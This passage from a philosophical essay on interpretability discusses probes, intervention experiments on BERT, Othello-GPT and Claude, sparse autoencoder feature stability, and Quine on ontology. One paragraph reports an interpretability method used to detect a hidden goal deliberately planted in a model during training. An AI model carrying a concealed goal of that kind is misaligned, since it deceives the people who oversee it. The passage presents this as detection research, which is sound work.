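This is a problem for probes that detect French, because counting words such as *dans* and *est* already distinguishes French texts from English ones almost perfectly. If the count is right 99% of the time and the best possible reader is right 99.5% of the time, even a probe that matches the best reader gives little evidence of anything beyond word counting. To support the example sentence, researchers need evidence about what later layers do with the direction.

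### Use

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether BERT uses parts of speech to predict words. They trained a linear probe to identify parts of speech from BERT's activations, then removed the directions the probe relied on. They repeated this with new probes until none did appreciably better than always guessing the most common part of speech. They then had BERT predict words from the reduced activations. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

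| Information removed | Probe accuracy beforehand | BERT's word accuracy | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Removing information about the 12 part-of-speech tags lowered BERT's accuracy at predicting words by 32 percentage points, compared with less than 5 for removing random directions. Some later summaries wrongly report that BERT predicted words almost as well without this information. That was true of phrase boundaries, which a probe could read easily but which BERT's predictions depended on very little, at least at this late stage of its computation. Across the six properties tested, Elazar and colleagues found no relation between how well a probe could read a property and how much removing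 it affected BERT's predictions.

In these runs, the input included the word BERT had to predict, which makes the task much easier. With the word hidden, as in BERT's training, removing the 12 tags lowered its accuracy from 57% to 33%, while removing directions at random left it at about 55%. But removing the tags took out 264 of 768 directions, and some of them probably carried other information. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct tags back and retrained the layers that followed, and accuracy recovered to 97%. Losing the tags is therefore enough to explain the damage, although BERT may have lost other information too. The result for 45 tags is harder to interpret because removing that many directions at random was already very harmful.

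Removing information can show that a model needs it. A more demanding test, used in the Othello experiments, is to replace one value with another and predict exactly how the output will change. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line, which turns it over. The legal moves therefore depend on the colours of discs all over the board.

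Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. They gave it each game as a list of squares, without the rules or a board. Its top-ranked next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorisation can't explain this, because the rate was only 0.02% for a network trained without the quarter of possible games that begin with one of the four opening moves.

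They then trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, but a probe with a hidden layer was wrong only 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. To test whether the network used this information, the researchers chose a square and adjusted the activations until the probe read it differently, for example as black instead of white. They let the network continue and compared its top moves with the legal moves on the edited board, counting each illegal move it included and each legal one it missed. Over 1,000 positions, it averaged 0.12 errors, while its original predictions averaged 2.68 when judged by the edited board. The researchers repeated this with 1,000 boards that no legal game could reach, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The training games can't have contained such boards, so this is particularly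 good evidence that the network computes its moves from something like the position.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a probe with a hidden layer might have computed the board state itself. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely answered this worry by changing the labels. They trained linear probes to tell whether a disc belonged to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). Accuracy rose from about 75% with black and white labels to as much as 99.6%. No single direction had worked for black because a direction for "mine" corresponds to black on one turn and white on the next. They could also change a disc's owner by adding a single vector at each layer, which reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10.

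One set of labels describes the network's directions better than the other, even though anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between "black" and "mine". The researchers had to discover which set fitted. This is a problem for the view that labels depend *only* on what suits the researchers.

The board only partly explains the network's moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, from around the middle of the game, the right moves often appear at an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough once few squares are empty. Editing the board still changed the moves late in the game, so the network seems to have more than one way of finding them. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) later trained seven language models on the game, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that all seven learned the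 layout of the board in similar ways.

Interventions now work on commercial language models too. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku with *attribution graphs*. They trained a network similar to a sparse autoencoder to replace parts of the model, then drew a graph for each prompt showing which features increased or decreased the activity of others. They checked the graphs by intervening on the original model.

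One of their experiments comes close to the example sentence. They asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The graphs showed features for smallness and for opposites that all three languages shared, and others specific to each language. When the researchers replaced one language's features with another's, the model answered with the new language's word for "big". When they replaced the feature for opposites with one for synonyms, the model answered in the original language with a word that meant "small". Harding's second test requires interventions as selective as these. But these are selected successes, since the graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

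Anthropic has since looked for concepts that Claude isn't writing about. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, describes a part of the model's activity called J-space. The J stands for the Jacobian, a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. Anthropic reports that researchers can influence the model's decisions by changing what is active in J-space. They also used it to detect a hidden goal they had planted in training. This is a better test than most because the researchers knew in advance what they should find.

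Researchers still label most features by the texts that activate them, which is evidence about what information a feature carries but not about how the network uses it. The title of a 2026 study by Goel, Kauvar and Turner, *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, states a result that fits Harding's separation of the two. A feature can have a good label based on its inputs and still have little effect on the model's behavior when researchers increase its activation.

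### Getting it wrong

The Othello interventions are designed to produce errors. After an edit, the network tends to output moves that are illegal in the actual game but legal on the edited board. If we say that it misrepresents the colour of one square, we can predict which illegal moves it will output. But the intervention caused this mistake, and Harding's third condition is more interesting when a model makes a mistake on its own.

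In Harding's own hypothetical example, BERT judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it treated "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, the researcher would shift the internal state for "waltzes" from the verb reading towards the noun reading, without changing anything else, and see whether the judgement improved. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the same idea to a small network that compares pairs of inputs. In a faulty version, an internal state treats two different inputs as the same, which helps explain why the final label is wrong.

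In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a more realistic case, Lindsey and colleagues found features that make the model decline questions about people by default, and "known answer" features that suppress this default when a name is familiar. The model says that Michael Jordan plays basketball but declines to say what Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, plays. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model claimed that he plays chess. Similar errors can occur without an intervention. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write. His name was probably familiar enough to suppress the default, even though the model had no correct title to give.

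Whether the model misrepresented itself as having an answer depends on how we label the features. If we label them "familiar name", they were right about Karpathy, and the error came from later processing that treats familiarity as a sign of having an answer. The English sentence about Marseille raised the same problem, but here it arises in a model that people actually used.

Harding's third test can help to choose between such labels. The Marseille sentence scored 1.9 along v. If researchers subtract 1.7 × v from its activations, the score falls to 0.2. Suppose the model then predicts the rest of the English text better. If the label is "French", the intervention improved the output by correcting an inaccurate state. If it is "French or associated with France", the intervention improved the output by making an accurate state inaccurate. The first explanation makes more sense. The copying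 test that Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe can't help to choose between the labels.

This reasoning assumes that accurate states generally help a model with its task. Yetman (2025) disputes this in *Representation in large language models*. A map of Toronto that is right only about the highways is fine for a driver who stays on them, and an accurate map misleads people who line it up the wrong way round. Yetman concludes that neither accuracy nor inaccuracy explains anything by itself, and leaves misrepresentation out of the conditions for representation. The objection shows that one improved prediction isn't enough to determine a label. It is less persuasive against a regular pattern, in which lowering the score helps on thousands of English texts about France and hurts on thousands of texts in French.

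### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Joshi and colleagues sort interpretability claims by the three rungs of computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causation. Evidence from one rung doesn't justify a claim on a higher one. They illustrate this with refusal, but parts of speech work just as well.

The weakest kind of evidence is *association*. A probe predicts the 12 tags from BERT's internal states with 92% accuracy, which shows that the tags are decodable. This result doesn't yet show that the tags affect anything, because the identity of the word might explain both the tag and BERT's prediction.

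Interventions provide the next level of evidence. Removing part-of-speech information from BERT lowers its word-prediction accuracy from 94% to 62%. Researchers can conclude that this intervention changes word prediction, on average, for texts like the ones they tested. They can't conclude that they have found *the* mechanism by which BERT handles parts of speech, or that the result will hold for very different texts.

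The top rung is *counterfactual* and concerns a single case, such as whether BERT would have accepted the sentence about John if its state for "waltzes" had indicated a noun. If so, that would explain the error, but we couldn't infer from this alone how BERT handles other sentences. Claims that a model misrepresented something belong on this rung, which makes them the hardest to support.

Joshi and colleagues think that counterfactual claims are largely unverifiable without data in which researchers control the concept in question. Yetman is more optimistic, because researchers can run a model repeatedly on the same input and change one state each time. Yetman is right about changes specified in numbers, since running the network again shows their effect. But nobody can be sure that a particular numerical change replaces "verb" with "noun" and does nothing else, and controlled data would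 help researchers check this.

Many published claims are stronger than their evidence supports. For example, researchers often check a description of an autoencoder feature by seeing whether it predicts when the feature is active. A correct prediction shows only an association, and according to Joshi and colleagues, such descriptions can score well even on random structure.

### Can any network match any algorithm?

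Intervention experiments also depend on the researcher's choice of a map from activations to values, such as one that assigns the value "French" to a state of layer 12. Researchers can then compare the network with a simple algorithm by changing a value in the algorithm, making the matching change to the activations, and checking whether the results agree. If they always do, the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network, meaning roughly that it describes the same causes and effects in less detail.

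In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can be as complicated as we like, any network matches any algorithm, under assumptions they consider reasonable. They also perfectly matched untrained language models to an algorithm for a grammatical task that those models can't do.

The map could be an enormous list. If every text produces slightly different activations in layer 12, the list can have an entry for each set of activations and label the right ones "French", however the network uses them. When an experimenter changes the value to "English", the list can supply activations that happen to produce English output. The match is perfect, but somebody could have made such a list for almost any network, so we learn nothing about this one from it.

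Most interpretability researchers avoid this by allowing only linear maps. The restriction does limit what a probe can find. Nanda and colleagues got no more than 37% accuracy from a linear probe on an untrained Othello network. But Sutter and colleagues point out that linear maps are the right ones only if networks encode information linearly, which is an assumption. Without that assumption, researchers have no principled way to decide how complex a map can be.

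Harding's treatment of probes suggests a partial answer. A map should be no more powerful than the later layers, because the model can't use information that those layers can't extract. This limit depends on the network rather than the researcher's taste, and it favours simple maps, since much of what a layer does to its input is linear. Harding admits that exactly which probes qualify is an open problem.

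The theorem doesn't make the example sentence trivially true, because the sentence says that layer 12 has a *feature*, which here means a direction, and a direction is a linear map. The theorem is a bigger problem for people who infer that a network represents something just because *some* way of decoding it passes the intervention tests.

### Are language models look-up tables?

Yetman uses the Othello results to argue more generally that language models work partly by processing representations. On this account, a state represents a feature (here, what is represented, such as the position on the board) if it meets all of four conditions. The state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables *robust* behaviour, which survives small changes in the circumstances, and the state helps cause that behaviour.

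The main alternative is that models are huge look-up tables that store inputs with suitable outputs. A look-up table should fail on inputs it doesn't contain, just as a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 doesn't include 13 × 12. Othello-GPT didn't fail when Li and colleagues left a quarter of the possible games out of its training. Yetman's other example is a study by Patel and Pavlick, who gave a GPT model 60 colour codes with their names and then prompted it to name others. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Patel and Pavlick then systematically rearranged the pairs so that each code had a new name but the colours kept their relations to one another. These pairs are very unlikely to have been in the model's training data, yet it scored 36%.

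Defenders of the look-up view can say that the retrieval is approximate. A translation table with no entry for "kitty" might return *chaton* because the word shares pairs of letters with "kitten". Yetman replies that a system which sorts inputs by shared features already has representations of those features. But if sorting by pairs of letters is enough, the conclusion that language models have representations is less significant than it sounds.

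Yetman uses evidence from inside the network as well as its behaviour. If we know only that Maha collected the children from a school she had never driven to from work, we can't tell whether she used a map, tried every road or kept turning right. To find out, we would have to look at what guided her, as probes and interventions let us do with a network. The strongest part of the argument is therefore the combined evidence that an inner state tracks the board, that interventions can alter this state, and that the network's moves then fit the altered board.

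This is a good argument against the claim that all of a model's behaviour comes from a look-up table, though Yetman accepts that some of it does. It is incomplete as an argument for realism about content. The four conditions mention information, causes and robust behaviour, all of which Egan already includes in what she calls the theory proper. Yetman also leaves open what determines the content of a model's states, and whether they represent the world or only text.

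### What each position can accept

The Othello work gives realists more support than any probe does. Researchers found that the network's directions fit "mine" better than "black", and by changing one state they could predict which illegal moves would follow. If later layers limit the choice of map, then facts about the network also rule out many gerrymandered contents. But realists can't yet choose between labels that predict the same effects on every text, and Kripke's problem is a reason to think such labels will always exist.

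Deflationists can accept all these results. They will say that the experiments found the vehicle, its causes and its effects, and that "mine" is our name for what was found. The correction test somewhat challenges their view, because it gives a reason to prefer the label "French" that doesn't depend on what a researcher is studying. They can answer that the test measures how well the model predicts text, and that "error" is still our word for a state that makes the model predict badly.

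For a positivist, the three rungs are a helpful list of what we should observe if different claims are true. Sutter and colleagues' theorem also fits Carnap's view, because whether a network matches an algorithm has no answer until somebody specifies which maps between them are allowed. But some rules for choosing maps suit the architecture better than others, and we can only find out which by studying networks.

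Wittgensteinians can point out that researchers have come to demand more before they use the word "represents", and that we can describe this change without finding an object the word names. Claude's "known answer" features also support their warning against moving from "represents" to "knows", since these features can apparently be active when the model doesn't know the answer, as in the Karpathy example.

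If it isn't literally true that Othello-GPT represented a square as the wrong colour, fictionalists have to explain why pretending that it did lets someone predict its moves on boards that no game could produce. If they answer that the story tracks a real state with real effects, they are again giving Egan's explanation.

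## Whether a network has one correct list of features

Quine thought that anyone who says things of a certain kind exist should be able to say when we have one of them and when we have two. His slogan was "no entity without identity". In *On What There Is*, he made fun of people who believe in merely possible objects by asking how many possible men are standing in an empty doorway, and whether the possible fat man is the same as the possible bald man. Sets meet his standard, because sets with the same members are the same set. He rejected propositions, understood as the meanings of sentences, because he saw no clear rule for when two sentences mean the same thing.

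The example sentence is true if layer 12 has at least one feature that represents French text, even if nobody could list the rest. But some researchers want a full list. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes the hope of going through all of a model's features to check, for instance, that it will never lie. This would require a complete list of features and a rule for what counts as one feature.

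### A red square

Suppose a small network processes pictures of coloured shapes. Red moves its activations along (1, 0) and squareness moves them along (0, 1), so a red square gives (1, 1). There are at least two ways to write this using directions of length one:

(1, 1) = 1 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1)

(1, 1) = 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71)

Both descriptions are exact apart from rounding, so the choice between them depends on a sparse autoencoder's penalty for using many directions. The single "red square" direction has the lower penalty whether the penalty is the sum of the coefficients (1.41, against 2 for the separate "red" and "square" directions) or the number of directions in use (1, against 2).

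*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives a larger version with three colours and three shapes. Six directions, one for each colour and each shape, can describe all nine combinations, but every picture needs two of them. With nine directions, one for each combination, every picture needs only one. An autoencoder with six directions might learn the colours and shapes, while one with nine does better by learning the combinations. Researchers set the number of directions before training, so they partly determine whether the autoencoder learns one for "red".

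The penalty doesn't depend on what the network does with these activations. Suppose a later layer uses only the first number, to decide whether to output the word "red". Then the network handles red separately, which is a good reason to list it. Another layer might respond only when the two numbers add up to more than 1.5, which happens only for red squares, and that would be a reason to list "red square". A network could easily contain both layers. There would then be nothing wrong with listing all three directions, but we couldn't have learned that from the penalty.

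### Lists that change with the seed and the size

Paulo and Belrose tested how much a list depends on luck by training two autoencoders on the sixth layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Both autoencoders saw the same text in the same order, and each learned 32,768 directions. They differed only in the random seed, which determines an autoencoder's starting weights. Paulo and Belrose then paired each direction in one list with a direction in the other so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall.

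The similarity of two directions was measured by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. A pair counted as one shared feature if both the directions and the weights that compute their coefficients had a cosine of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the directions met both conditions. Even with nine seeds, about 35% of the directions in an average list appeared in none of the other eight lists. For the much larger Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 directions per list, the lists from two seeds shared 30% of their directions.

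Some of the unmatched directions were interpretable. One list had a direction for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well. Its partner in the other list responded to a few characters inside a longer word. The overlap between lists fell when the lists were longer or when more directions could be active at once, and it rose with longer training. Lists from autoencoders that penalise the sum of the coefficients overlapped more than lists from the newer *TopK* kind, which keeps a fixed number of the largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero.

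A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 45 degrees. This is stricter than it sounds, because two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost always close to right angles. But it can't be the identity rule that Quine wanted, because if A is the same thing as B, and B is the same thing as C, then A has to be the same thing as C. The "red square" direction has a cosine of 0.71 with both "red" and "square", so by this rule it is the same feature as each of them, although "red" and "square" are at right angles to each other. Matching directions one to one hides this problem when there are two lists, but the problem can return with a third. The rule is a sensible measure of how similar two lists are, but we can't use it to determine how many features there are.

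Leask and colleagues call a list of features *canonical* if it is unique, complete and made of items that can't be divided further. They tested the last two conditions on autoencoders for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, whose lists ranged from 768 to 98,304 directions. To test completeness, they inserted directions from a longer list into a shorter one. Directions unlike anything in the shorter list usually improved its reconstruction of the activations, so the shorter list was incomplete. For example, the list of 1,536 had a direction for the phrase "make sure", and the list of 768 had nothing close to it.

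To test whether the features found by one autoencoder could be divided further, researchers trained a second autoencoder on the first one's 49,152 feature directions. The second autoencoder expressed the direction for Albert Einstein as a sum of directions for scientists, famous people, German things and a few others, such as words that start with a capital E. It accounted for about 55% of the variation among the original directions.

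This is good evidence that the longer lists contain combinations, as the coloured shapes would lead us to expect, but weaker evidence about the network. The second autoencoder is also trained to use short sums, so we have no more reason to think it finds the network's own parts than we had with the first. The result shows that the Einstein direction can be divided into parts such as "scientist" and "German", but not that GPT-2 builds it from them. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist. They advise researchers to choose the length of list that suits the task, which is close to Carnap's view that we choose an inventory when we choose a language.

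Counting features gets harder still if a feature isn't a single direction. GPT-2's activations for the days of the week, for instance, lie roughly on a circle. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained autoencoders on points from a circle and found that the autoencoders kept improving as they used more directions, each covering a shorter arc. Someone who counts directions could therefore find 4, 8 or 24 features in one circle. In a simulation with one very common feature of this kind, an autoencoder with 100 million directions found only 3 million features, because most of its directions went to the common one. Michaud and colleagues don't know whether this happens in real models. When their points also varied in distance from the centre, the autoencoders soon stopped improving with extra directions.

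### Telling features from noise

One way to pick the right list might be to check which directions have labels that make sense. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by replacing the trained weights of Pythia models with random numbers. They trained autoencoders on both versions and sampled 100 directions from each. A language model wrote a label for each direction and then used the label to predict which tokens activated it.

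In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the labels worked about as well for the random network as for the trained one, but in the smallest, with 70 million, they worked better for the trained network. Heap and colleagues also ran a control that fed the network new random numbers for every occurrence of a word, and the labels then did little better than guessing.

One possible explanation is that a random network still turns the same word into the same numbers each time, so an autoencoder can find a direction for *dans*, and "the French word *dans*" is an accurate label for it. That direction exists in the random network, but training didn't put it there, and the network can't use it to write French. Heap and colleagues did find a clear difference in later layers, where directions in trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens, while those in random networks mostly responded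 to one or a few. A label that covers many different French words is therefore better evidence of something learned than a label for one word. In a related 2026 result, Shi and colleagues found that autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, treats the problem as one of false discoveries. Anyone who compares thousands of directions with some property will find a few that fit it by luck. Enkhbayar therefore gives each direction a *knockoff*, an artificial variable that has the same correlations with the other directions but no connection of its own with the property. A classifier then receives both the directions and the knockoffs. A direction counts as a discovery only if the classifier relies on it much more than on its knockoff.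 Cases where the classifier relies more on the knockoff are used to estimate how many discoveries are due to luck.

Enkhbayar applied this to the 512 most active directions in a list for Pythia-70M, using 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. 129 directions passed at a setting meant to keep false discoveries to 10% on average, so we should expect at most about 13 of them to be false. This guarantee assumes that the activations follow a bell curve, which is a rough approximation because they are usually zero.

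Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations. That doesn't follow, because the test was only about sentiment, and a direction that tracked French perfectly should fail it. The knockoff procedure also takes the autoencoder's list as given, so it can be used to find which items on the list go with a property, but not to check whether the list is the right one. If the property were being a red square, the "red square" direction would pass easily, and nobody would learn whether the network had a separate direction for red.

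### What returns in every run

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often each feature reappears when an autoencoder is retrained. They trained 96 autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2, with 16,384 directions each, changing only the random seed. For every direction in one autoencoder, they counted how many of the other 95 had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a direction had a match in about 75% of the others, but few directions were near that average. Many had a match in almost every run, and a smaller group had a match in almost none.

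Gerasimov and colleagues removed some of the stable directions and, separately, four times as many unstable ones, to compensate for the unstable ones being active less often. Removing the stable directions did much more damage, both to the reconstruction of the activations and to GPT-2's predictions. Unstable directions tended to concern spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their descriptions, compared with 11% for stable directions.

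The unstable directions were not random either. Suppose one run finds these three directions:

(1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1)

and another run finds these:

(2/3, 2/3, 1/3), (−2/3, 1/3, 2/3), (1/3, −2/3, 2/3)

If coefficients can be negative, either set describes every point in the same three-dimensional space. But no direction in one set has a cosine above 0.67 with any direction in the other, so by the matching rule the two runs have nothing in common. Gerasimov and colleagues found something similar on a larger scale. Individual unstable directions hardly ever reappeared in another run, but together they filled much the same region, or *subspace*, in each run. By their measure, this region had about 60% as many dimensions as the whole space, compared with about 80% for the stable directions. This regularity is real but loose, because two lists could agree on so large a region and still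 differ in most other ways.

The share of features that return across training runs with different random seeds depends heavily on how many features the researcher allows to be active at once. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained TopK autoencoders with 8,192 directions on Pythia-70M, using three seeds for each setting. When 64 directions could be active at once, about 64% of the directions returned in all three runs. With 128 the figure was 56%, and with 256 it was 3%, partly because most directions were then hardly ever active.

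Lim and colleagues found that directions in crowded regions were more stable than isolated ones. They had expected the reverse, because a crowded region seems to leave more freedom in where to put each direction. One explanation is that crowded regions contain the network's most important concepts, so every run devotes many directions to them. Another is that in a crowded region some direction will always be close enough to count as a match.

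To decide between these explanations, they checked whether matched directions were active on the same tokens. The typical correlation between matched directions was 0.90, while the second-best match had a correlation of almost zero. This is strong evidence that the matches are genuine. It also suggests a better rule of identity, that two directions are the same feature only if they respond to the same inputs and point roughly the same way. Both conditions come in degrees, so the rule will have borderline cases, but so do the rules we use for counting clouds or hills.

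### The strong feature hypothesis

In 2024 Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, coined the term *strong feature hypothesis* for a view many researchers seemed to assume without stating. According to this view, everything a network computes with is a direction, each direction has one meaning people can understand, and a long enough list of directions would describe the network completely. Smith accepted the weaker claim that networks represent many things as directions, but argued that the strong claim was probably false.

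Smith argues that the world doesn't come divided into simple concepts. "Greyhound", for example, could be a simple concept of its own or a special case of "dog". We can always make finer distinctions by lengthening the list of features, until it has one direction for every example in the training data. That list would reconstruct the training data perfectly but explain nothing. The example of the coloured shapes, which Leask and colleagues took up, also comes from Smith.

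Some of a network's internal states may also have no meaning outside the calculation. A computer program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but the counter doesn't stand for anything in the program's input. If a network has states like this, a researcher who tries to label them by looking at the texts that activate them will find no sensible label, even though the result depends on them.

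Smith's most far-reaching argument comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that a system can know things *tacitly*, without any internal state that stands for them. A chess program may reliably pick the better move by searching through thousands of later positions, but it needn't contain a state that represents why the move is better. Nor can every ability depend on consulting a representation. If a network recognises French by using a French feature, something must have switched that feature on for French texts, and explaining this by another French feature would raise the same question again.

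I find this argument against a complete list convincing. It doesn't count against the French feature, because a network can have explicit states for some things and not for others, and interventions can show that a particular state makes a difference. But finding the feature explains less than one might think, because a feature that responds to a few common words and one that responds to grammar could have the same label. We would have to study the earlier layers to tell which we had.

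A defender of features can reply that the lists disagree because autoencoders are limited, not because features don't exist. The best support comes from Gerasimov and colleagues, though they weren't responding to Smith. They pooled the directions from many runs, removed near-duplicates, and built new autoencoders from the directions that recurred most often. After a little more training, these described GPT-2's activations almost as well as an ordinary autoencoder does. So most of what an autoencoder captures can come from a core of features that doesn't depend on the seed.

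All 96 runs used the same method with the same settings, which weakens the reply. In the toy example, every run with enough room would learn "red square", whatever its seed, because the penalty always favours it. Agreement between seeds rules out luck, but not a bias that all the runs share. Smith was more cautious in 2024 but now thinks the strong hypothesis is wrong.

### Artefacts, structure or patterns

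If there is no complete list, one could conclude that features are artefacts of the autoencoder. People who hold this view are committed to the existence of the activations, the autoencoder and the directions it learns, but not to any corresponding division within the network. Much of the evidence fits this view, especially the effects of seed, list length and the number of active directions. The stable features fit it less well, because they carry most of the signal and respond to the same tokens from run to run. The view can also apply only to particular features, since some directions come from probes and pass intervention tests without any autoencoder. There would be strong evidence against it if several methods with different assumptions found the same directions and those directions predicted the effects of new interventions better than rival directions did.

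*Structural realists* think science tells us about relations and not about the things that stand in them. Henri Poincaré noticed that when physicists replaced one theory with another, they often gave up the old entities but kept the equations. Joshi and colleagues suggest a similar view of *identifiability*, the question of what the evidence can settle. A quantity is identifiable if all the explanations that fit the evidence agree on it. For example, if we describe a triangle in different coordinate systems, the numbers for its corners change but the lengths of its sides stay the same.

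Joshi and colleagues describe an autoencoder that learns from pairs of texts that differ in some unknown set of concepts. If its assumptions hold, it provably recovers the concepts that vary, except for their order and scale. But if sentiment and topic always changed together in the pairs, it could not separate them. No method could separate red from square using only pictures in which everything red is square and everything square is red. To separate "French" from "associated with France", researchers need English texts about France and French texts about Japan.

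How strong structural realism is depends on which redescriptions are acceptable. If we may only reorder and rescale the features, the list itself survives, and the view hardly differs from ordinary realism about features. If any reversible transformation is acceptable, very little structure survives. Even the fact that a probe can separate French texts with a straight cut disappears, because some transformations bend straight lines. A reasonable compromise is to allow any change of axes that keeps straight lines straight. The French texts are then still separable from the rest, but there is no fact about whether "red" or "red square" is the real feature beyond what later layers do with each.

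A structural realist can therefore accept most of what the example sentence says about layer 12, but not that the feature is an item on a privileged list. None of the five papers in Culcu's review took this position. Joshi and colleagues are more cautious than structural realists usually are, because they tie structure to the interactions available to researchers and say that identifiability is not about what entities exist. The finding that subspaces recur even when single directions don't is what a structural realist would hope for. The view would be weakened if those subspaces also changed with the method or the length of the list. It would also be weakened if very different methods kept finding the same individual directions, because there would then be little reason to believe only in the structure.

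Dennett offered a third view, that a pattern is real if noticing it lets us describe or predict something more briefly than we could by listing every detail. The direction in the earlier example sorts 9,300 of 10,000 texts correctly, so someone who knows each text's language can state which side of the cut-off every score falls on with one rule and 700 exceptions. Dennett accepted that another person might use a more complicated rule with fewer exceptions, and that both patterns could be real.

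Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, apply this idea to language models. They argue that the structures linguists describe, such as the hierarchy of phrases in a sentence, can be real in a model even if they don't correspond neatly to any single mechanism. Two critics, Nefdt and Ladyman, object that linguistics is unlike the standard example of a real pattern, the Game of Life. In that grid of cells that turn on and off, complex patterns arise from a few simple rules, whereas linguists give a tidy description of something messy. Futrell and Mahowald answer that beliefs are a better comparison. Most of us believe that the moon isn't made of cheese, although we may never have thought about it and probably have no separate brain state for it. Knowing what people believe still helps us predict what they will do.

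On this view, nobody has to choose one list of features for the coloured shapes. "Red", "square" and "red square" can all be real patterns, just as a forest, its trees and its oaks are all real. People who take this view are committed to the existence of regularities that make the network easier to predict, but not to one mechanism behind each regularity. They do have to relax or give up Quine's demand for a definite count.

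Patterns are too easy to find. A direction for *dans* in a random network also lets us predict activations from words, so it counts as a real pattern, but we learn nothing useful from it about what that network writes. Someone who says that French is a real pattern in a trained model should therefore mean a pattern that connects French input with what the model goes on to do. That claim would fail if the label "French" stopped predicting the model's behaviour on new kinds of text. It would also lose most of its point if an equally short description of the mechanism that didn't mention French predicted the behaviour better.

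Futrell and Mahowald's argument suits the sentence "this model represents French" better than it suits the example sentence. Saying that layer 12 has a *feature* that represents French text is a claim about mechanism, because it gives the pattern a particular location and form. That claim could be false even if the whole model handles French in a way worth describing as representation. The representation might be spread over several layers, or lie in a region with no preferred direction. Researchers can check whether layer 12 has this feature without first listing all the model's other features.

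## Whether denying representations is an ontological claim

"No state of this network represents anything" looks like a claim about what exists, just as "there is no dentist in the village" does. There is even an old puzzle in which denying that something exists seems to require admitting that, in some sense, it does. Still, people who doubt that anything in layer 12 represents French sometimes present their view as having no ontology. They think realists add something to the world, while they merely decline to add it.

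### The riddle of non-being

Quine imagines an opponent, McX, who believes in something that Quine doesn't. McX can describe their disagreement by saying that Quine refuses to recognise certain things. Quine seems unable to describe it, because if he says "there are things that McX recognises and I don't", he has said that there are such things. Eliminativists about networks, who hold that no state of a network represents anything, have the same problem. A realist can accuse them of overlooking the representations in layer 12, but they can't reply that there are representations that only the realist believes in.

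The underlying riddle goes back to Plato. If Pegasus doesn't exist, what are we talking about when we say so? McX concludes that Pegasus must exist somehow, and when pressed he says that Pegasus is an idea in people's minds. Quine replies that there may be such an idea, but it isn't what people deny when they deny that Pegasus exists. Nobody confuses the Parthenon with the idea of the Parthenon. Similarly, an eliminativist can agree that researchers have the idea of a French feature while denying that the feature exists.

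A subtler opponent, Wyman, says that Pegasus is a possible thing that happens not to be actual. But we also deny that impossible things exist. For example, no direction gives the same activations a score both above and below 1.4, and Wyman can't say that this truth is about a possible direction, because no such direction is possible. He has to say that talk of impossible things is meaningless. Quine objects that mathematicians often prove a statement by assuming its opposite and deriving a contradiction, which they couldn't do if contradictory assumptions were meaningless.

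Quine's solution uses Russell's theory of descriptions. When we say "The author of *Waverley* does not exist", we seem to refer to a person and then deny that the person exists. Russell analysed the sentence as "either nothing wrote *Waverley*, or two or more things did". That sentence is false, because Walter Scott wrote the novel, but it is meaningful, and no part of it appears to name the author. We can treat names the same way by replacing them with descriptions. "Pegasus" can become "the winged horse that Bellerophon captured", and if we can't think of a description, we can invent a verb and say "the thing that pegasizes".

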